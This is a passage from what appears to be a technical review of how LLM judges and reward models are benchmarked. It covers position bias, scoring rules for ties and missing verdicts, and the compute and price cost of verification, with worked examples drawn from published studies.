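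Ulusan and colleagues use the strict rule, which requires the right verdict in both orders, for their main pairwise results. They report 59.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 and compare it with 70.1% when the same model scores each proof separately, but Claude's mean pairwise accuracy over the two orders is 77.4%. Comparing proofs therefore looks harder than rating them when the strict rule is used, but not when mean accuracy is used. The strict rule also changes the ranking of judges. It puts Selene-1-70B five points above GPT-5.2, while mean accuracy puts it nine points below.

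*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly more lenient version. The benchmark has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Every judge sees each pair in both orders. A pair counts as right if both verdicts are correct, or if one is correct and the other is a tie. It counts as wrong if the verdicts are opposite or both are ties. In the example the judge never declares a tie, so it scores 60. If it had answered "tie" instead of picking the wrong answer on 10 of the pairs it decided by slot, it would have scored 70.

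### Is the strict rule fair to judges?

Tan and colleagues justify their rule by arguing that a judge that gives opposite verdicts is guessing or cannot reliably distinguish the answers. That is reasonable, but the rule doesn't detect guesses by scalar models. When a scalar model has no useful information about a pair, it still gives the two answers slightly different scores, and the better answer gets the higher score about half the time. Because the scores don't depend on order, these correct guesses pass the strict test.

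Suppose that a scalar model and a judge can both tell the answers apart on 44 of 100 pairs and have to guess on the other 56. The scalar model guesses right on half of those 56 and scores 72. If the judge guesses independently in each order, it also averages 72 in a single order, but it guesses right in both orders on only a quarter of the 56 pairs, so it averages 58 under the strict rule. If the judge instead always picks the first answer on those pairs, it scores 44 under the strict rule and 100 when the preferred answer always comes first.

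The chance score therefore depends on the rule. Under the strict rule, guessing independently in each order would be expected to score 25%, and always picking the first slot scores zero. Tan and colleagues nevertheless use a baseline of 50%. They describe GPT-4o with a plain prompt, at 50.9%, as no better than random guessing, and most of the judges fine-tuned for the task as significantly below that level. A guesser would be expected to score 50% if it always kept its first guess when the order was swapped. JudgeLM-7B's 25.1% is about what independent guesses would score, and GPT-4o is well above that.

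The rule also affects their comparison between families. Skywork, a developer of reward models, trained both a generative judge and a scalar model from Llama-3.1-8B. On JudgeBench the judge scored 53.4 and the scalar model 62.3, an apparent lead of nine points. The judge gave opposite verdicts on 18.9% of the pairs, and it never declared a tie or failed to answer, so it was right in exactly one order on each of those pairs. Adding half of them to its score gives a mean accuracy of 62.9, slightly above the scalar model's score. The same calculation raises Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge from 57.4 to 66.6, above the best scalar model in the paper (64.3).

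Some rankings are the same under every rule. OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort scored 80.9 on JudgeBench, far above every scalar model there. If a judge without ties beats a scalar model under the strict rule, it also beats it in either fixed order and on average, because the other rules can only add to the judge's correct pairs. The rules can disagree only when the scalar model's accuracy lies between the judge's lowest and highest results, as 72 lies between 60 and 85.

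Mean accuracy over the two orders is the fairer main score for a table that ranks both families. Chance is then 50% for every model, and a judge that favours one slot gains no advantage, though each pair requires a second call. An adjacent column should show the share of pairs on which the two orders give opposite verdicts, because a user who can make only one call per pair will encounter that inconsistency in practice.

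The strict count is more useful to someone who plans to keep only the consistent verdicts, for instance when labelling training data. Even then, the number of pairs that remain and how often the verdicts on them are right describe the result better. In the example, 70 pairs remain and the judge is right on 86% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 would keep 65% of the proof pairs and be right on 92% of those, while Kirin's network would keep only 24% and be right on about 79%.

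Four answers in one prompt can appear in 24 orders, and two calls cannot balance them. Rotating the list by one place after each call puts each answer in each slot once over four calls. This balances the slots, but not every combination of neighbouring answers.

### Reducing the bias in training

The usual remedy is to shuffle the answers during training, so that favoring one position brings no extra reward on average. Xu, Liu and colleagues did this with Rubric-ARM, a system in which one model writes a rubric and another applies it to two answers. Across six benchmarks, its accuracy varied by an average of 1.3 points across two fixed orders and a mixed one. Some variation of this size would remain even without an order effect, because Rubric-ARM's judge runs at temperature 1.0. RRM-7B varied by 22.1 points, and the two versions of RM-R1-7B by 4.6 and 6.2.

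Xu and colleagues say that shuffling greatly reduces position bias, but they did not train a version of Rubric-ARM without shuffling. Rubric-ARM also differs from the other verifiers in its base model, rubrics and training method. Rubric-RM, an earlier system by some of the same authors, varied by only 2.5 points without reinforcement learning, so rubrics may account for part of the stability.

Training a model on replies in random order removes the reason to favour a slot, but a particular saved version can still have the bias, and only a swap test will find it. Kirin's network was trained this way and still had a large preference for the first slot after two passes through the data. The preference had disappeared by the fourth pass.

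A network's design can rule the bias out altogether. In a later experiment, Kirin trained a network $g$ that reads both replies and defined its final score as

$$s(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[g(A,B) - g(B,A)\right]$$

Swapping the replies reverses the sign exactly, so the order part is zero for every pair. This network reached 65.6%, compared with 64.9% for a similar one that scored each reply separately. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so reading the replies together may not have helped. The formula also works for a judge that is already trained and gives probabilities with its verdicts, as long as it is run in both orders every time.

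### Order effects when a judge rates one answer

Rating each answer separately removes the effect of answer order, but a judge's prompt may contain other lists. Rubric prompts often describe what each score from 1 to 5 means, and the judge has to choose one of the descriptions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) treat this as a multiple-choice question and test whether an option's position affects how often a judge chooses it.

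They presented the five scores in ten orders, with each score appearing twice in each position. A judge with no position preference would then choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option more often, at 27.8% compared with 16.8% for the last, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% for both. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also shifted the scores.

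This bias distorts a ranking less directly than a preference for one of two answers does. The rating options have the same order for every answer, so a general shift raises or lowers all the ratings together, whereas in a pairwise prompt anything that favours one answer counts against the other. But the shift does not cancel completely, and reordering the options changed which of several candidate answers was rated highest on 15% to 41% of prompts. Ratings on a five-point scale are often close or equal, so a small shift may change the winner.

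A scalar reward model doesn't choose from a list of scores, so it avoids this problem too. For a judge, averaging over several random orders worked about as well as averaging over the balanced set of ten. Averaging improved agreement with human ratings mainly for judges with a strong bias, and about two-thirds of the gain came from the first three orders.

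## Scoring ties and missing verdicts

A judge that rates answers one at a time can give two of them the same score for two reasons. The answers may be equally good, as "red" and "green" are when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Or one may be slightly better, but not by enough to show on a scale of ten whole numbers, so both get an 8. Most benchmarks label one answer to each prompt as the best, so they count every tie as a failure to find that answer, even if it is barely better than the other.

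Scalar reward models almost never tie, because their scores have many digits. They can tie when the software cuts off long texts and leaves two answers identical, as happened to Kirin. Low numerical precision can also cause ties. In bfloat16, a compact number format often used to run language models, scores between 8 and 16 are spaced 0.0625 apart, so two similar answers can get the same score. Computing the output layer in 32-bit arithmetic prevents nearly all of these ties.

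### How often ratings tie

Malik and colleagues noticed that judges often gave the same rating to more than one answer in a set of four, but did not report a tie rate. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate two answers to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-4 had preferred one answer in each pair. The paper reports a strict accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the preferred answer got the higher rating, and a lenient accuracy, which also counts ties as correct. Subtracting the strict figure from the lenient one gives the tie rate, and averaging the two gives the accuracy with half credit for ties.

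| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower | Accuracy with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% | 74.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% | 51.2% |
| Mean of all 12 judges | 1 to 5 | 33.8% | 53.2% | 13.0% | 60.4% |
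| Mean of all 12 judges | 1 to 10 | 43.2% | 35.6% | 21.2% | 61.0% |

Doubling the number of grades raised strict accuracy by 9.4 points on average, but the share of pairs in which the preferred answer got the lower rating also rose, by 8.2 points. The finer scale therefore broke ties correctly only about 53% of the time, and accuracy with half credit for ties barely changed. InternLM2.5 did no better than chance on the pairs it had previously tied. Some of those pairs may have been close to equal in quality, in which case a tie described them better than GPT-4's preference did.

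Ratings also bunch near the top of the scale. On the ten-point scale, Qwen2.5 70B and the Selene judges gave even the rejected answers an average rating between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look strong when a judge reads them in isolation. The ratings vary between runs too. Over ten runs at temperature 0.7, the steadiest judges gave an answer its most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time.

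Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested whether judges do better when they rank items than when they score them. Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, read 2,046 short descriptions of what a simulated lunar lander did from a given moment on. They scored each description from 0 to 10 and, in a separate test, ranked groups of descriptions with ties allowed. The correct order was based on the simulator's own reward.

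Flash gave 731 of the descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0. As a result, half of the pairs Yu derived from its scores were ties, compared with 2.7% of those from its rankings. With half credit for ties, Flash's scores were right on 55.3% of pairs and its rankings on 65.7%. Flash-Lite tied on 47% of the score-derived pairs, and its scores were right on 57.1% of pairs and its rankings on 64.3%. A test that used only scores would therefore have put Flash-Lite, the weaker model, first.

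Ties account for at most about half of the ten-point gap between scoring and ranking. Excluding ties, Flash's scores were right on about 61% of pairs, still below the accuracy of its rankings. Ties account for less of the gap if the tied pairs were also the harder ones. Both formats were close to chance on pairs with nearly equal outcomes, so a ranking without ties can include many arbitrary choices.

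### Full, partial or no credit

Suppose a judge rates four answers to each of 100 prompts. On 50 prompts the correct answer alone has the highest rating, on 30 it ties for the highest rating with one wrong answer, and on 20 a wrong answer has the highest rating. The judge's score depends on how much credit it gets for the 30 ties.

Malik and colleagues give $1/k$ of a point when the correct answer is one of $k$ answers that share the highest rating. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) use the same benchmark without its Ties domain, but count every tie as wrong. Girrbach and colleagues publish a lenient figure that gives ties full credit, but they use it to show how common ties are, not as a score.

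| Credit for a tie that includes the correct answer | Score of this judge | Score of a judge that rates everything 8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1/k$ of a point | 65 | 25 |
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Full point | 80 | 100 |

A scalar model that gets 60 of the prompts right scores 60 under all three rules. It beats the judge if ties earn nothing and loses under the other two rules. Giving full credit for ties makes the score useless, because a judge that rated every answer the same would get a perfect score.

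The $1/k$ rule gives the expected result of breaking ties at random. If $k$ answers share the highest rating and a random draw picks one of them, it picks the correct one with probability $1/k$. In the example, the expected score is

$$50 + 30 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 65$$

Picking the winners at random would give the same score on average as fractional credit, but it would add chance variation, as a random answer order does.

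Lail and Markham chose their rule to avoid rewarding judges that don't distinguish between answers. Girrbach and colleagues used random tie-breaking for their main comparisons but make a similar complaint about it. Under random tie-breaking, a judge that ties on 50% of pairs, gets 40% right and gets 10% wrong scores 65%, and they argue that its true ability is much lower. But a scalar model with the same knowledge would also score 65%, because its lucky guesses earn credit, as they do under the strict rule for answer order. The $1/k$ rule is therefore fairer for a table that includes both families, and it also predicts what happens in best-of-N selection, where ties must be broken.

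The choice of tie rule can change how much a technique appears to help. Lail and Markham's baseline was a single rating per answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which scored 71.7% and tied on 20.4% of prompts. Averaging eight ratings raised the score to 81.5% and cut the tie rate to 4.5%. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one wrong answer, the $1/k$ rule would have given 81.9% and 83.8%, a gain of about 1.9 points instead of 9.8. The real gain under that rule is probably larger, since some ties must involve three answers or leave out the correct one. Lail and Markham describe their baseline as matching the standard protocol, but their tie rule gives lower scores than the leaderboard's rule would for the same ratings.

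Code can also give ties full credit by accident. The RewardBench 2 data lists the correct answer first in each set of four, and many standard functions for finding a maximum return the first of several equal values. Code that passes the ratings to such a function in their original order therefore resolves every tie in the judge's favour, and the judge in the example would score 80. Shuffling the answers first, or computing $1/k$ explicitly, avoids the error.

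### Getting finer scores from a judge

Token probabilities can refine ratings as well as yes-or-no verdicts. Girrbach and colleagues ask the judge to output only a number, read the probability $p(n)$ of each rating $n$ and compute the expected rating:

$$S = \sum_{n=1}^{10} n \, p(n)$$

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.1, an 8 with 0.6 and a 9 with 0.3. Its expected rating is 8.2. Another answer has probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the same ratings, so its expected rating is 7.9. The most likely rating is 8 for both answers, but the expected ratings put the first ahead. If some of the probability falls on tokens that are not ratings, the score will be too low unless the weighted sum is divided by the total probability of the ten ratings.

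For most judges, these expected ratings did at least as well as ten-point ratings across pairwise benchmarks, and so did the judge's probability of "yes" when asked whether the answer was good. The largest gains were about five points of average accuracy. Ties between ten-point ratings were already broken at random, so the decimals must contain some real information about quality.

The method doesn't work for every judge. Prometheus-v2 7B, a model trained to evaluate answers in a fixed format, failed completely because it didn't follow the instruction to output a number or a "yes" immediately. Qwen3 14B's weighted token probabilities were a poor guide to quality. For such judges, Girrbach and colleagues trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations, which recovered a useful score. This requires labelled training data and access to the weights, so the result is no longer the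 score of a prompted judge.

Someone who can't see token probabilities can average several sampled ratings instead. Eight ratings from 1 to 10 have 73 possible means, so ties become rarer. Lail and Markham also added to the prompt one sentence describing what mattered in each domain, such as valid reasoning in maths. This lowered the tie rate from 20.4% to 17.4% with one rating, and from 4.5% to 3.2% with eight.

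Averaging eight samples can lower the tie rate without making the judge better at discriminating between answers. If two answers have the same expected rating, their eight-sample means will usually still differ, but which is higher is random. Better discrimination should raise accuracy even when ties already earn $1/k$, whereas replacing ties with coin flips leaves that accuracy unchanged on average. Averaging has no effect if the judge gives the same rating every time, as it normally does at temperature zero.

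### The Ties domain of RewardBench 2

The Ties domain has 102 prompts, each with several correct answers. A good evaluator should rank every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. Some prompts come with more than 20 answers, so the code from Ai2, the institute behind the benchmark, only has generative judges rate answers in this domain, not pick the best one.

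Write $C$ for the correct answers to a prompt and $W$ for the wrong ones. The accuracy test requires that even the lowest-scored correct answer beats the highest-scored wrong one:

$$\min_{c \in C} r(x,c) > \max_{w \in W} r(x,w)$$

The margin test requires that the gap between those two answers exceeds the spread among the correct answers:

$$\min_{c \in C} r(x,c) - \max_{w \in W} r(x,w) > \max_{c \in C} r(x,c) - \min_{c \in C} r(x,c)$$

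Because the spread can't be negative, an evaluator that passes the margin test also passes the accuracy test. Malik and colleagues combine the two results into a weighted score, but they describe the combination only in words and give no weights.

Suppose that a scalar model scores the seven colours of the rainbow between 3.0 for indigo and 4.1 for red, a spread of 1.1. The result then depends on its score for pink, the best of the wrong answers:

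| Score for pink | Gap between indigo and pink | Accuracy test | Margin test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 | Passes | Passes |
| 2.2 | 0.8 | Passes | Fails |
| 3.2 | −0.2 | Fails | Fails |

In the middle row, the model ranks all the answers acceptably, but the score gap between red and indigo is larger than the gap between indigo and pink. A policy trained on these scores would get a stronger push from indigo towards red than from pink towards indigo. Malik and colleagues want the signal for correctness to be larger than the signal that makes correct answers less diverse.

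Multiplying all the scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes neither test, so scalar models with different score ranges can share the column. Other transformations that preserve the ranking can change the margin result. For example, if correct answers have raw scores from 3 to 6 and the best wrong answer scores 1, the gap is 2 and the spread is 3, so the margin test fails. The logistic function turns 3, 6 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.953, 0.998 and 0.731. The gap is then 0.22 and the spread 0.04, so the test passes. A verifier that outputs the probability of "Yes" would therefore have an easier test than a scalar model with the same preferences on its raw scale.

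Rounding a judge's ratings to whole numbers can improve or worsen its results on the two tests. Suppose its underlying scores for the correct answers range from 8.6 to 9.4, and the best wrong answer scores 8.4. Without rounding, the gap of 0.2 between the lowest correct answer and the wrong one is smaller than the spread of 0.8 among the correct answers. Rounding gives every correct answer a 9 and the wrong one an 8, which passes both tests. But if the correct answers range from 8.4 to 8.6 and the best wrong one scores 7.6, the unrounded scores pass both tests, while the rounded scores fail both because the lowest correct answer ties with the wrong one at 8.

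Ideally, equally good answers get exactly the same rating here, but a scalar model has almost no chance of achieving this. If its scores for correct answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about $1.1\sigma$ for two answers and $2.7\sigma$ for seven. The margin test therefore gets harder for a scalar model as the number of correct answers grows.

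Neither family has a clear advantage. Among the top systems on RewardBench 2, the language-model judges score from 67.2 to 90.6 on Ties, and the other systems from 67.4 to 88.9. Scalar models' scores depend heavily on training. The best one that Malik and colleagues trained from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one set of preference data, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both. The accuracy test is fair across families, except for the ties that coarse ratings cause. The margin test is best used only to compare systems with the same type of score, and a new comparison should report the two results separately.

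### Refusals, filters and unreadable replies

A scalar model returns a number for any text. A generative judge may decline to evaluate a harmful answer, the provider's content filter may block the request, or the reply may contain no readable verdict. A reasoning verifier can also reach its output limit before giving a verdict.

Suppose a judge gives a verdict on 90 of 100 four-answer prompts and is right on 72 of them. Its score is 72 if missing verdicts count as errors and 80 if the evaluator leaves those prompts out. Treating each missing verdict as a four-way tie gives 74.5. A scalar model that gets 76 of the 100 right would rank above the judge unless the evaluator leaves out the prompts with missing verdicts.

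Lail and Markham took the last whole number in each reply as the rating and retried up to three times if the reply didn't end with a number from 1 to 10. They couldn't score prompts that Microsoft's Azure filter refused, so the sample size varied slightly between their experiments. They list 1,753 prompts, ten fewer than the full benchmark has in the same five domains, and nine of the ten missing prompts are in Safety. To check whether the missing prompts distorted their results, they repeated the main comparison on the 1,710 prompts that all conditions shared. The combined gain from averaging and the added sentence was 11.9 points both times.

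Missing prompts can distort a comparison between families more seriously, because filters mainly block harmful content. Malik and colleagues warn that providers' filters may have blocked some of their Safety requests. The Gemini and Claude models in their table of top systems score between 88.1 and 90.9 on Safety, while the Skywork scalar models score between 92.2 and 96.9. Filtering may explain part of that difference but probably not all of it, since the two LMUnit judges are built on open models and still score only 90.7 and 91.3.

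A content filter can raise a judge's score. For each Safety prompt, the correct answer is a refusal and the three wrong answers comply with the request. If the judge sees all four in one call, a single harmful answer can cause the filter to block the whole verdict. If the judge rates them separately, the filter may let the refusal through and block the rest. Code that gives blocked answers the lowest rating would then award the judge a point, even though the judge never rated the wrong answers.

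In a shared table, scoring a missing verdict as a tie among all the answers is consistent with the $1/k$ rule, because a user with no verdict can still pick at random. The table should also show the number of missing verdicts for each cause next to the score. Readers who plan to run the judge without the provider's filter can ignore the requests it blocked, but unreadable replies will probably recur with the same model and prompt.

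## Counting the cost of each verdict

In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) timed a scalar model and a reasoning verifier on sets of 32 solutions to competition maths problems. On one Nvidia H100 processor, the scalar model scored a set in 1.66 seconds on average. The verifier, which checked each solution twice, took 57 minutes. A leaderboard that lists only accuracy does not show this difference.

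### What one verdict requires

A scalar model processes all the tokens of the prompt and answer in parallel, in a single forward pass, and outputs a number. A generative judge processes its input in the same way but then generates its output one token at a time, with another pass for each new token. A model with $P$ parameters performs roughly $2P$ arithmetic operations per token, for both input and output. Output tokens take much longer because their passes have to run one after another, and providers charge more for them.

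Lail and Markham list OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.4 as of spring 2026: $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, a rating that uses 1,000 input tokens would cost $0.0055 with a 200-token explanation and $0.0625 with 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Rating all four answers to the 1,763 prompts in RewardBench 2's five regular domains takes 7,052 calls, which would cost about $39 with short explanations and $441 with long reasoning.

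Judging answers in both orders and taking several votes multiplies the number of calls. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites, judges every pair twice with the sides swapped. Comparing every pair among $n$ answers in both orders takes $n(n-1)$ calls, which is 12 for four answers and 56 for the eight samples a training step might have to score. Taking five votes on each comparison would raise those numbers to 60 and 280.

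In best-of-N selection, the solutions themselves also cost money. Producing $N$ solutions takes $N$ long generations, and checking each one $M$ times takes another $NM$, so the total is

$$N + NM = N(1+M)$$

For 32 solutions checked twice, that makes 96 long generations. A scalar model needs only the 32 solutions and 32 forward passes.

This count assumes that a check is as long as a solution. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with $N(1+\lambda M)$, where $\lambda$ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 2 for its trained verifier because the verifier's analyses tended to be longer than the solutions. The formula applies when the same model, or one of equal size, writes both the solutions and the checks.

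### What reasoning added in 2024

Zhang and colleagues trained discriminative and reasoning verifiers on grade-school maths and then tested them on harder problems. Choosing among 32 solutions to each college maths problem, the discriminative verifier was right 53.0% of the time and the reasoning verifier 56.1%. On elementary maths, the gap was only half a percentage point (90.6% and 91.1%).

Most of the gain came from the reasoning. The version that answered "Yes" or "No" directly did about as well as the discriminative verifier, or slightly better. On college maths, even a single analysis per solution beat the discriminative verifier, although the 56.1% figure comes from averaging 32 analyses.

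On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the reasoning verifier matched the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions, or five instead of 32. Needing fewer solutions does not by itself reduce total compute, though, because the reasoning verifier wrote 32 analyses of each one. If an analysis took as much compute as a solution, the total would be $5 \times 33 = 165$ units, compared with little more than 32 for the discriminative verifier. The real ratio is uncertain because the solutions and analyses came from different models.

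### Comparisons at equal compute

Singhi and colleagues compared reasoning verifiers with self-consistency, in which a model solves a problem many times and the most common final answer is chosen. They sampled up to 256 solutions per problem and up to 32 checks per solution. A verifier trained from Llama-3.1-8B did better than self-consistency when both used the same number of solutions, but at equal compute self-consistency did better until the budget became large.

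| Model and problems | Compute needed to match the best vote | Gain over the best vote | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier, AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

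The verifier's advantage was largest on difficult problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. Voting fails there because the correct answer may be rare among the samples, but a good verifier can still find it.

The best way to split compute between solutions and checks also changed with the total amount. The optimal number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the optimal number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is total compute. With ten times as much compute, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

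These results show when a reasoning verifier is worth using over self-consistency, which uses no evaluator, so they do not compare the verifier with a scalar model. Montgomery and colleagues compared a scalar model with a reasoning verifier on solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Their scalar model had 1.5 billion parameters. The reasoning verifier was Heimdall, which its developers had trained from the 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the solutions.

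On its own, the scalar model was a poor selector. With 32 solutions per problem on AIME 2025, taking the highest-scoring solution gave 60.8% accuracy, while a plain vote gave 66.6%. A few wrong solutions with very high scores can mislead best-of-N selection, and more samples make such solutions more likely. Montgomery and colleagues therefore combined the scores with the vote, choosing the final answer $a$ that maximises

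$$\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,a_i=a} r_i \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a+1}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of solutions that reach answer $a$, and $r_i$ is the score of solution $i$. The first term is the average score of those solutions, and the second is a penalty for answers that few solutions reach, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5. This combination reached 69.1%. Heimdall's result combines scores with vote counts in a similar way, so both evaluators' results use the vote.

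Generating 32 solutions took $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ operations. Scoring them with the scalar model added 2%, while a single Heimdall check of each added more than 150%. The combined scalar method was more accurate below a total of $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or 22.5 minutes per problem, and Heimdall was more accurate above that. A budget of $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations is enough for about 34 solutions with scalar scores, or about nine that Heimdall checks twice.

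Size explains much of the difference in operations. Heimdall used 76 times as many operations as the scalar model to check the same solutions, but it has about 20 times as many parameters. A scalar model of Heimdall's size would reduce the gap to roughly a factor of four, and scoring would add about 40% to the operations used to generate the solutions, instead of 2%. The gap in time would remain wider because the scalar model would still generate no text. Montgomery and colleagues compared a small evaluator that uses little compute with a large one that uses much more, so their crossover is not a general boundary between scalar models and reasoning verifiers. The method also needs short final answers that can be counted as votes, which essays and ordinary chat replies don't have.

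### Results in favour of reasoning

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) separates the effect of reasoning from that of model size. It tests Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, with reasoning on and off, and plots the change in accuracy against the ratio of tokens used in the two modes. With reasoning off, larger models judge more accurately than smaller ones, which leaves less room for reasoning to help. The trade-off also varies by domain and benchmark, so an accuracy gain in one setting does not justify using reasoning in all of them.

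A reasoning verifier can also save compute by stopping the search early. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier to reason about two solutions and rate each from 0 to 10. The solver generates two solutions, then generates more only if the verifier judges both wrong. When the maximum number of solutions was low, this method was more accurate than self-consistency. At higher limits, it matched self-consistency with as little as a third of the tokens. With Qwen3-32B as the solver, it reached 77% on AIME 2025 with 75% of the tokens.

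This looks better for reasoning verifiers than the results of Singhi and colleagues, but the vote in this comparison always used its full quota of solutions, when it could also have stopped once enough answers agreed. Some of the saving may come from stopping early rather than better judgement.

### What more votes buy

GPT-5.4 gained 6.7 points on RewardBench 2 when Lail and Markham averaged three ratings per answer, and 9.8 points when they averaged eight. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini rose from 64.8% with one rating to 74.8% with three and 79.2% with eight, and GPT-5.4 nano rose from 52.3% to 65.4% and 71.4%. They turned reasoning off for every model, so the test covers prompted judges that write short explanations.

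They also tried to save money by mixing judges. The mini model rated every answer eight times, and the full model's ratings counted for more when the mini model's were inconsistent. With settings chosen on other prompts, this blend scored 80.2% at 6.1 times the cost of a single full-model rating. Eight full-model ratings scored 81.5% at 5.0 times that cost. The blend was tested on only about 340 prompts, so its lower score may be due to chance, but it cost more and showed no benefit.

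Mixing helped so little partly because inconsistent ratings were a weak sign of error. They separated wrong verdicts from right ones with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the rating of one answer out of four also rarely changes which answer wins.

Adding votes does not help if most of them repeat the same mistake. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined solutions from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the accept-or-reject verdicts of eight language-model judges. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Asking the same judges again will not change the majority verdict on those answers.

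To see when voting helps, let $T_k$ be the probability that a majority of $k$ calls accepts a correct answer, and $F_k$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If a share $p$ of the solutions is correct, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,T_k}{p\,T_k + (1-p)\,F_k}$$

Adding votes lowers this share when it raises $F_k$ by a larger factor than $T_k$. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised $T$ from 0.931 to 0.955 and $F$ from 0.507 to 0.534. If half of the solutions were correct, the share would fall from 64.7% to 64.1%. In practice, nine calls changed the rate of correct final answers by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

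On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, voting over nine judge calls instead of using one added 1.2 points with four solutions per question and 4.8 points with 64. Iyengar then fixed the total budget and counted each judge call the same as a solution. Compared with the best division of that budget, always using nine calls lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, while always using one call lost 0.1 and 2.6. Choosing the number of votes therefore requires a trial on similar questions.

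### A ranking that changes with the budget

Lail and Markham report enough detail to compare judges at the same price. Their unit of cost is the price of rating each of the four answers once with GPT-5.4. When a judge produces several ratings in a single call, the provider charges once for the input ($a$) and separately for each output ($b$), so $k$ ratings cost $a + bk$. For GPT-5.4, one rating costs 1 unit and eight cost 5.0, so $b \approx 0.57$ and $a \approx 0.43$. Token prices and the published cost of eight ratings give similar estimates for the smaller models.

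For each budget, the table shows the accuracy reached with as many ratings as the budget allows, up to eight. The scalar model is hypothetical, with an accuracy of 75% and a cost below 0.1 units.

| Budget | Scalar model | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **75.0%** | 52.3% (1 rating) | Too expensive | Too expensive |
| 0.3 | **75.0%** | 69.6% (5 ratings) | 64.8% (1 rating) | Too expensive |
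| 1.0 | 75.0% | 71.4% (8 ratings) | **77.7%** (6 ratings) | 71.7% (1 rating) |
| 5.0 | 75.0% | 71.4% (8 ratings) | 79.2% (8 ratings) | **81.5%** (8 ratings) |

The leader changes twice. Nano beats mini at 0.3 units but loses to it at 1.0. The scalar model would rank first on a leaderboard with one rating per judge and third on one with eight.

Lail and Markham count ties as errors, so part of each judge's gain here comes from breaking ties. If ties received fractional credit, a single GPT-5.4 rating might beat mini at a budget of 1.0, so an accuracy-cost curve should score them that way.

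A higher price does not guarantee better judgement either. With eight ratings each, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 84.8% at a cost of 1.3 units, beating GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 5. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges whose cost per decision varied up to 49-fold at June 2026 prices, and found that cost did not predict accuracy.

Expensive judges may be worth their price on harder material. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges of agents that operate computers. Across its full set of cases, a 42-fold cut in price lowered accuracy by only about three points. On the hard subset, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, while the best judge costing under $3 for the full set scored 57.0%. Claude cost about $100 for the full set. An average over mostly easy cases can understate how much less accurate a cheap judge is on hard ones.

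A new comparison can fix a budget in advance and let developers choose how their systems use it, or plot accuracy against cost for several numbers of votes. The curve is more useful because readers have different budgets. Anyone who reports only its best point should choose that point using a separate set of questions. The table should also give the number of calls, the average input and output tokens, the time taken on named hardware, and the price with its date. These measures can differ widely. In the comparison by Montgomery and colleagues, scalar scoring added 2% to the operations but only 0.1% to the time.

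### When cost hardly matters

Someone who needs only a few verdicts, or who runs a benchmark once, can reasonably ignore cost. At the GPT-5.4 prices above, 500 verdicts cost about $31 in total if each uses 4,000 tokens of reasoning, and the staff time needed to choose a cheaper judge would soon cost more than that. For these uses, the relevant number is the highest accuracy a system reaches at any reasonable price.

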